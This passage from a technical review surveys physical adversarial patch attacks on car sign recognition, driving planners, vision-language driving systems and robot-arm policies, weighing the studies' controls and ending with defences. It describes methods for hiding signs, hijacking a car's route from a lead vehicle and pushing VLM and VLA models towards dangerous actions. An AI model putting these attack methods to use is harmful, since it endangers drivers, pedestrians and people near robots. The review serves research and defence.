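| All conditions | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Pasting gave badly wrong results at close range and steep angles, where real patches almost never worked. The reconstruction was much more accurate in those conditions. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement with the photographs, but this figure compares only the two overall averages, in which errors can cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points. A car travelling at 30 mph has to detect a stop sign from at least 15 metres away, so the reconstruction is least reliable at the distances that matter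 most for driving.

Its comparisons between patches are more useful. Patches optimised without expectation over transformation (EOT) almost always failed outside the view they were made for. Optimising over changes of angle, position and size considerably widened the range of views in which a patch worked, but optimising over only blur and noise did not. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at steep angles and long distances. In 28 driving scenes, the ranges were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. When Yuan and Zhang measured hiding attacks, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch. The same correction would have lowered the 71.2% for RP2.

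### Hiding signs from four production cars

Two earlier studies had tried sign attacks on commercial vehicles, but each tested a single model and tried each attack only once. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 under an agreement with the manufacturers.

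C1 displays stop signs to the driver, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, Zhao's stickers and FTE. They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each sign and 30 combinations of car and pattern. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

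The test counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The display shows a speed limit only as the car passes the sign, but it shows a stop sign before the car reaches it.

All four cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed in all three drives and 2 succeeded in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The two successful attacks, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's stickers computed on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from C2.

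The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Comparing that with the new rate exaggerates the drop, because the original rates come from tests on detectors and the new one is based on whole drives. The 51.6% also averages three very different figures: 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for Zhao's stickers and 89.8% for FTE. FTE, with the highest transfer rate, failed in all ten of its combinations, while RP2, with the lowest, succeeded in one, so an attack's transfer rate between research detectors was a poor guide to its success on a car.

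Three drives per combination is also a small sample, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail on all three drives in about 5% of tests. Wang and colleagues argue that more drives would probably give the same results, because each approach gives the camera many chances to detect the sign. More drives would also have taken so long that the daylight changed.

The two successes are strong evidence of a repeatable error in a commercial product. The last 30 metres take about 13 seconds at 5 mph. If a pattern had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for all 13 seconds in only about a quarter of drives, and would do so in three consecutive drives only about 1.4% of the time. The patterns must therefore have worked almost continuously. As with other hiding attacks, the error has no confidence score.

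### Memory for signs and the two formulas

To explain the low success rate, the researchers parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores a sign and its location until it has passed that location. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most.

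Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because the system remembers a sign after a single detection, whether or not the sign is real.

The researchers turned this into two formulas. Let d be the distance over which the detector can find the sign, v the car's speed and t the time the system needs to memorise a sign. During the approach, the system then has

m = d / (v · t)

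chances to memorise it. Suppose a test has measured the per-frame success rate fᵢ in each of n equal stretches of road. Each stretch contains m/n of these chances, and the formulas treat fᵢ as the probability that the attack succeeds at each one. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so its probability of success over the whole approach is

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n)

where Π means multiplying over all the stretches. An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance, so

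SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

If an attack has one chance in each of five stretches and a 50% success rate at each, the probability of hiding a real sign is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, because the attack must succeed every time. The probability of making a false sign appear is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, because one success is enough. Both attacks would have a per-frame success rate of 50%. At equal rates, hiding a sign can never be easier than making one appear, since a pattern that succeeds at every chance has also succeeded at least once.

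These formulas assume that the chances are independent, which is probably not quite true, because a pattern that fools a network at 20 metres will often fool it at 18 metres too. In the extreme case, where the pattern works either at all five chances or at none, both probabilities are 50%. The real gap between hiding and appearing is therefore probably smaller than the formulas give.

Using new measurements of white-box attacks, the researchers calculated how often each would hide a stop sign for a whole approach.

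| Attack | Average per-frame success | Calculated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's stickers | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average fell from 39.1% to 12.6% when the attacks were transferred to six other detectors. The appearing attack by Zhao's group had a much higher calculated success, at 87.6% white-box and 64.2% after transfer. The group's nested pattern, designed to work both near and far, raised the per-frame rate of an appearing attack by 22 percentage points. It made almost no difference over a whole approach, because the simpler pattern already had a calculated success of 98.2%.

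The exact values depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured. One second was long enough for three of the cars, but the true value could be much shorter, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For a car travelling 30 metres at 30 mph, m is about 2 if t is one second and about 45 if t is 0.05 seconds. A pattern with a 90% success rate throughout would hide the sign in 79% of approaches if t is one second, but in less than 1% if t is 0.05 seconds.

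### Why memory cannot be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked on the cars. Comparing their two sets of results directly tests this idea.

| Car and sign | Car remembered the sign | Successful patterns |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
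| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory was not the main obstacle to fooling these cars. C1 does not remember stop signs, yet it resisted every pattern. C2 does remember them, and it was the only car that any pattern fooled.

A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns did not transfer to the cars' networks. That would fit C1 and also C2's different responses to its two signs, since the car remembers both. The researchers support their explanation by noting that the formula's 12.6% is close to the 6.67% on the cars. But the 12.6% comes from six research detectors, and many other causes could produce a similarly low rate.

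Memory may still have mattered for C3 and C4. A pattern could have hidden the speed limit for most of the approach and failed because of one brief detection, and the display would look the same if the pattern had never worked. Researchers would need the network's output for each frame to tell these cases apart, and the manufacturers do not publish it. Wang and colleagues leave the causes to later research, including why C2 was easier to fool than many research detectors. They can rule out stored maps as the reason the attacks failed, because no map would list a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

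### Slow drives, good light and two kinds of sign

The car-park speed limit of 5 mph probably affected the results, because m in the formula grows as the car slows down. If memorising a sign takes one second, a car covering 30 metres has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph and about 2 at 30 mph. A pattern with a 90% success rate would hide the sign in 24% of the slow approaches and 79% of the faster ones. The tests may therefore have underestimated the danger at normal speeds for the cars that remember signs, although motion blur and bumps could weaken a pattern on a real road.

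All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, within a narrow range of brightness, and covered only stop signs and 25 mph signs. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. The rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt version of Zhao's stickers performed better, so weak copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

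Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested one model from each of four of those brands. Different models from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so the real share could be much lower.

The tests left out attacks that make a car misread one sign as another, such as McAfee's strip of tape on a speed-limit sign. A car that misreads a speed limit from far away could correct itself as it gets closer if the later reading replaces the one in memory. Otherwise, it would keep showing the driver the first reading.

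### Appearing attacks and better transfer, 2025 and 2026

The four-car study did not test appearing attacks, which should be easier according to its formulas. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test of them on two commercial systems. The researchers drove each car past their printed patterns ten times per scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between drives, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one drive would not influence the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, and the overall success rate was 97%.

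This agrees with the prediction and is much better evidence of repeatability than a single drive. It does not isolate the effect of memory, because a pattern that fooled the network in every frame would succeed with or without memory. A comparison with ordinary pictures of signs would also help, since unoptimised pictures on billboards and T-shirts have made production cars stop. As in the four-car study, an attack succeeded if the sign appeared on the car's display, and a false speed limit there does not necessarily change the car's speed.

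Hiding attacks would need better transfer to work on more cars. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, propose a method called AdvAD, which optimises one patch p against several detectors at once:

minimise over p: Σₘ αₘ · Lₘ(p)

Lₘ is the loss for detector m, which falls as the patch works better, and αₘ is that detector's weight. The method adjusts the weights during the optimisation so that no single detector dominates. A patch that fools several networks should be more likely to exploit a weakness they share with other networks.

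The researchers trained the AdvAD patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on both and on SSD, an older detector. On a standard set of photographs, the patch lowered SSD's mean average precision to 32.1, compared with 56.9 for a plain grey patch and 37.5 for the best rival patch. SSD was the only detector in the comparison that had not been used to train the patch, so the evidence for transfer to unknown networks comes from only one detector. Each rival patch was trained on a single detector, which gave AdvAD an advantage.

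Zhu and colleagues also put the patch on trucks in a driving simulator and printed it for real scenes. They describe high success rates in the physical tests, but give only example pictures, without rates, for both settings. The detector received images from the simulator but did not control a car, so the tests do not show whether the missed detections would last long enough to make a tracker drop a vehicle ahead.

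## Networks that steer, fly and move robot arms, 2017 to 2026

Some networks turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, a planned path or the next movement of a robot arm. Researchers call these networks policies and have attacked them since 2017. Their errors are harder to count than those of a sign-recognition system, whose output is either right or wrong. A steering angle can be wrong by 1° or by 30°, and the machine may recover from either. Most of the results below come from simulation or recorded drives. A few come from small drones, a model car and robot arms, and none comes from a full-size vehicle driven by a network.

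### Measuring a wrong action

OpenVLA is an open-source vision-language-action model that controls robot arms. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that OpenVLA splits the range of each position or rotation number into 256 steps and chooses one, as a classifier chooses a class. It therefore assigns a probability to each step, but an error of one step changes the number by only about 0.4% of its range.

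The researchers measured the size of the error instead, with a score they call normalised action discrepancy:

NAD = (1/I) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − aᵢ\*| / dᵢ

Here aᵢ is the network's output for number i, aᵢ\* is the correct value, dᵢ is the largest error the range allows, and I is how many of the seven numbers the attack targets. If a number can run from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.5, the largest possible error is 1.5, so an output of −0.1 scores 40%.

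They also counted failed tasks, and the two measures often give different results. In simulation, an attack designed to make the first number as wrong as possible reached a discrepancy of 21.0%, while a simpler attack that only made the correct step less likely reached 14.1%. Both made the robot fail 99.8% of its tasks. Forcing a single number to zero usually caused at least 87% of tasks to fail, but only 67.6% failed when that number controlled rotation about one particular axis, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

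An error also has to last long enough to move the machine. Suppose a patch pushes a robot's hand b millimetres off course at every step, and the policy corrects a share k of the displacement it sees. The displacement e then follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₜ + b

and levels off at b/k. With b = 2 and k = 0.1, the hand ends up 20 millimetres off course, which may be enough to miss a handle. If the push stops, only 12% of the displacement remains after 20 more steps. Without any correction, the hand would be 40 millimetres off after 20 steps and still drifting. A patch can increase b and reduce k at the same time, because the network that makes the error is also the one that should correct it.

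### Video games, painted lines and small drones

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to networks that play Atari games. Small changes to the picture made the networks play much worse, even when the researchers had computed the changes on a different network. The changes covered the whole screen, so they were not localised anomalies.

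Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a network steered the car directly from the camera image. The attack worked well when the car was turning right and less well when it was driving straight. It adjusted only a few properties of the lines, such as position and angle, and did not need the fine detail of an optimised patch.

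Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) moved to real hardware in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, attacking a small drone that used a network to locate and follow a person. A second drone carried printed patches into its view and lured it away. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, describe this as similar in spirit to their own attack on cars, because the patch travels with the attacker. It can therefore stay in view, while a sticker on a wall stops working once the machine has passed it.

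### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many recent driving networks score a fixed set of candidate paths, in some cases more than 16,000, instead of outputting a steering angle. The car then follows the highest-scoring path. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the networks fragile, because a dangerous path may score only slightly below a safe one.

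Let m be the gap between the two scores. If disturbing the network's features by a distance D can change either score by at most L · D, an attack can reverse the order only if

2 · L · D > m

With a gap of 0.4, the safe path's score has to fall by only 0.2 if the dangerous path's score rises by the same amount. The inequality is only a necessary condition for a switch, though the paper presents it as sufficient. It rules out disturbances that are too small to cause a switch, but doesn't establish which larger ones will.

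DERAIL, a white-box attack, changes the planned path so that the car would drive forwards into traffic, veer off the road or brake suddenly. Bouzidi and colleagues tested it on four planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives that calculates what would happen if the car followed the planned path for the next few seconds. The test is open-loop, so the planner can't correct its path after a mistake.

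One version of the attack added faint noise to the whole front-camera image, computed separately for each image. The other pasted a patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle ahead, at half the vehicle's apparent width and height. The paper calls the patches physical, but the researchers did not print them. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

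| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | No noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 25.8% |

The two sets of figures without an attack differ, probably because the patch tests used only scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby.

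Random patches caused almost no extra collisions, so optimisation accounts for nearly all of the optimised patches' effect. That effect was large for DiffusionDrive and very small for GTRS-DP, the planner most vulnerable to noise. GTRS-DP's overall driving score fell by 80.1% with the noise and by 2.9% with the patch. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could therefore pick the wrong planner.

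Bouzidi and colleagues say the patch results were weaker because one patch has to work in many images, whereas they fitted the noise to each image. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they used a single noise pattern for every image in a separate test, the planners' scores still fell by 28% to 76%. The patch's small area and changing position probably matter more. The patch tests also favoured the attacker, because the researchers trained a new patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive.

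The paper's headline success rate is harder to use because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. By that standard, random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases. For GTRS-Aug, the success rate was 47.8% with a random patch and 50.8% with an optimised one, although the optimised patch more than tripled the collision rate. Small samples can also mislead. On one drive, a random patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 25% and an optimised patch raised it to 33.3%, but those percentages match just 2, 3 and 4 collisions in 12 scenes.

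Noise computed for one planner had almost no effect on planners with a different design, so an attacker would need to know a lot about the car's software.

### Driving systems that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to describe the road and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patch attacks on three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator.

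The attack was black-box. The researchers sent images to a system, read its answers and adjusted the patch, using about 6,000 queries for each patch. Because the systems phrase their answers differently, the researchers used CLIP's text network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and then minimised

L = 1 − cos(e_answer, e_target)

where e_answer and e_target are the lists for the system's answer and for the sentence the attacker wants. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, which should mean that the sentences have much the same meaning.

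In one scene, the attacker placed the patch on a bus-shelter advertisement beside a pedestrian crossing to make the system recommend accelerating. In the other, the attacker placed it on a billboard beside a highway to make the system recommend a right turn into a concrete barrier. Across both scenes, the three systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch.

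In frames taken every half second, the longest run in which the attack succeeded averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or roughly three seconds. The researchers conclude that waiting for three to five frames to agree would not protect the car. At 85 kilometres per hour, the speed in the highway scene, a car travels about 70 metres in three seconds.

These results measure the systems' advice, and the paper does not report whether the simulated car hit anything. It also has no control with a random pattern or an ordinary advertisement on the same panel. The advertisement would be the more useful control, because it would show how often these systems misread everyday billboards.

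The patch also made the systems' descriptions of the scene worse. They mentioned the pedestrian in 90% to 95% of frames without the patch and in 21% to 48% with it. LeapVAD had the highest figure under attack, at 48.2%, but recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames. These percentages add up to 116.6%, so if both cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned a pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of them. Those descriptions may not all have been correct, however, because the researchers searched for words such as "pedestrian", which would also count a sentence saying there was no pedestrian.

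### Steering a car from the vehicle ahead

Sun and colleagues tried to control a car's whole route. In their attack, JackZebra, the attacker drives in front of the victim in a car with a screen on the back. The attacker prepares five patches in advance: two meant to steer the victim left by 6° or 18°, two to steer it right by the same angles, and one to keep it straight.

To compute each patch, the researchers solved

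minimise over δ, maximise over c: L(δ, c)

where δ is the patch, L is low when the victim plans the path the attacker wants, and c is a limited disturbance to the background and to other inputs such as satellite positioning. Unlike expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises for the average case, this method looks for a pattern that still works in the worst surroundings the search can find.

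During the drive, a rear camera on the lead car tracks the victim, and the attacker's software calculates the steering correction it wants:

Δφ = −k₁ · l − k₂ · Δθ

Here l is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route, Δθ is the angle between the victim's heading and that route, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. The screen then shows the patch that produces the steering angle closest to Δφ. Lane-keeping software uses the same kind of feedback. A patch doesn't have to work perfectly, because the next one can correct its errors.

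The researchers tested two driving networks in CARLA: SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a smaller convolutional network. The main tests assumed that the attacker had a copy of the victim's network but could not see its outputs during the drive. An attack succeeded if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination in time. Attacks succeeded on 34 of 39 routes for each network. They succeeded less often on longer routes, in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

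When the patch changed, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time and TCP's did so 78% of the time. Random changes in steering would do so about half the time, so the patches had an effect but did not give precise control.

Sun and colleagues do not report an important control, the same drives with a blank screen or a random pattern. The lead car drove along the attacker's route, about 12 metres ahead, and a driving network may tend to follow the car in front. The lead car's path could therefore have contributed a lot to the 34 successes.

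On one route, the victim followed the attacker's path to the end in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Two failures happened in heavy rain, which blurred the screen, and the third happened at a cloudy sunset, when reflections changed the screen's colours.

Sun and colleagues also tried local gradient smoothing, one of the early defences that Chiang and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks. It reduced successful hijacks of TCP on routes with one junction from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In four of the five failed hijacks, the car still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away. The defence therefore did little to stop the car from going the wrong way, even though the attackers had not optimised their patches against it.

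To test black-box transfer, the researchers computed patches on one version of TCP and used them on two others across four routes. Those two versions completed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. All three versions use the same type of image network, so the result is little evidence of whether the attack would work on a car with an unknown design.

### Robot arms and unoptimised patches

Controls matter even more for robot arms, because policies sometimes fail without an attack and an unfamiliar pattern can make them fail more often.

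In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The robot made 500 attempts at each of four groups of tasks. It failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with their strongest optimised patch. They computed that patch with full access to the version of OpenVLA trained for one group of tasks, and it also worked on the versions trained for the other three. A patch computed on a version trained with data from real robots also caused failure every time. They call this their physical setting, but the robot was still simulated.

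Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks were trained on only a few kinds of robot, seen from a narrow range of camera positions, and had learned to rely on the arm's appearance. Earlier work found that patches can contain concentrated evidence for a class, and these patches may similarly contain concentrated evidence about the robot's position.

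Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. They used a diffusion model to gradually alter a harmless picture so that it pushed the robot towards a chosen action, such as staying still. In the black-box version, the attacker sends images to the policy and sees only the actions it outputs. The default budget was about 205,000 queries per patch.

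The control was the harmless picture that the optimisation started from. With OpenVLA in simulation, the failure rate was 23.5% with no patch, 39.5% with the harmless picture and 86.0% with the black-box patch. On the group with the longest tasks, the rates were 46.3%, 67.0% and 80.0%, so adding the harmless picture did more damage than optimising it. The same control casts doubt on a rival black-box method in the paper, whose "attack success rate" of 42.3% is hardly higher than that of the harmless picture. The evidence for the new attack was much stronger on π0-FAST, another vision-language-action model, where the failure rate was 14.5% with no patch, 20.8% with the harmless picture and 100% with the black-box patch.

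The broadest comparison is by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They placed a square pattern, 25 centimetres wide, on the table under the object the simulated robot had to handle. They had full access to one policy, FastWAM, and optimised the patch to maximise

‖H_patch − H_clean‖ / ‖H_clean‖

where H_patch and H_clean are the features FastWAM computes just before it chooses a movement, with and without the patch. The attack does not specify a wrong movement. It only makes these features as different as possible from their normal values. A second version of the patch maximised the angle between the two sets of features instead.

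The researchers then tested the patches on FastWAM and, without changing them, on four other policies. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The table gives failure rates for the angle-based version of the patch, over 400 attempts per condition.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
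| FastWAM (white-box) | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |

A random pattern accounted for more than half of the extra failures for FastWAM and about a ninth for LaWAM. The attack transferred between policies even though their designs differ and the attackers used no information from the other four. But all five policies had learned the same set of simulated tasks, which may have made transfer easier.

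The patch's location mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to three other places on the table, FastWAM failed 14% to 27% of the time, less often than with a random patch under the object (37.8%). A patterned placemat under a cup could therefore make such a robot fail, even if nobody designed it to.

An attacker can also choose which part of a task goes wrong. In the six tasks that involved two movable objects, the researchers moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots then completed only 2% to 3% of tasks, but in 87% to 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. This test had no random patch for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the patch's pattern contributed.

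Other attacks since 2025 require less information. Xu, Koh and colleagues (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) disrupt the match between image features and instruction features without needing to know the policy's design. They also propose a defence and report that it reduces the damage. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2026) compute a patch from only the first part of a robot's run and leave it in place for the rest, so it has to work on images the attacker has not seen.

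The same attack can produce very different failure rates in different tests. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch optimised over many moments and positions. Liu and colleagues placed their version of it under the object, and π0 failed 51% of the time, compared with 23.8% for a random patch. Han and colleagues tested the method on the related π0-FAST, which failed 26.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for their harmless picture. The two studies used different policies and placements, and either difference could explain the gap.

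### Tests on a model car and real robot arms

The attacks have had less testing on hardware, and the controls there are weaker.

Sun and colleagues tried JackZebra on a DonkeyCar, a small model car with a camera. A server ran the TCP network and sent the car steering commands, and a second model car drove ahead with a phone as its screen. The first car's instructions were always to go straight. The table shows its average steering angle, where negative values mean left.

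| Patch on the screen | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4° | +0.3° |
| Left | −20.5° | not tested |
| Straight | −5.3° | +0.2° |
| Right | +13.1° | +10.0° |

The experiment had no random-patch control. The opposite responses to the left and right patches partly make up for this, because pictures that confused the network merely by being unfamiliar would be unlikely to steer it left and right on demand. This assumes that the lead car did not turn as well, which the paper does not specify. The reported results cover one sequence of patches in each room.

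In the real-world test of the 2024 robot study, Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials in which a UR10e industrial arm grasped, placed and manipulated objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials, compared with 100% in simulation. They describe the arm's movements during successful attacks as erratic and dangerous to people nearby. They report no comparable failure rate for the arm with a random patch. In simulation, OpenVLA failed nearly a quarter of its tasks without a patch, so the attack may not have caused every failure on the real arm.

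Han and colleagues gave a Franka arm the task of putting a slice of bread in a basket. When they put the printed patch in the camera's view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused a repeatable error, at least on that arm and task. But the paper's main text gives no success rate, and the demonstration does not show whether a harmless picture would also have stopped the arm.

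Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies of their patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no rates.

### Whether the machine corrected the error

In the Franka demonstration, the arm recovered as soon as the patch left its view. In JackZebra, the victim car likewise returned to normal driving when the attacker switched the screen off at red lights and stop signs. Between junctions, the car also kept correcting towards its planned route, which may be why longer hijacks failed more often. These corrections had limited effect because the attacker could show another patch as soon as the car began to recover.

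The controllers did not help much either. As in lane-centring software, a separate controller steers the car along the path that SimLingo or TCP has planned, and it follows that path accurately even if the path is wrong.

Extra cameras gave little protection. In the main DERAIL noise tests, the attack altered only the front camera's image, and the planners still chose dangerous paths despite clean images from the left and right. Attacking only the left camera raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 41.2%. The robots in Liu and colleagues' tests had a second camera on the wrist, but the patch was also visible from there. The robots also received measurements of the arm's position, which could show where the hand was but not the cup.

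A check outside the network might work better. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that none of their four planners tests the chosen path against simple rules of geometry and motion before the car follows it. Such a check could reject a path that runs into the vehicle ahead, provided its information about that vehicle came from something other than the attacked image. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the joint positions estimated from a robot's camera with the positions its arm can physically reach.

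To counter route hijacking, Sun and colleagues recommend checking the camera's input against maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over a longer period. The attacked car in their simulation already had a satellite receiver and a planned route. A separate monitor could have compared the car's position with the route, detected a wrong turn and stopped the car, even without identifying the image that caused the error.
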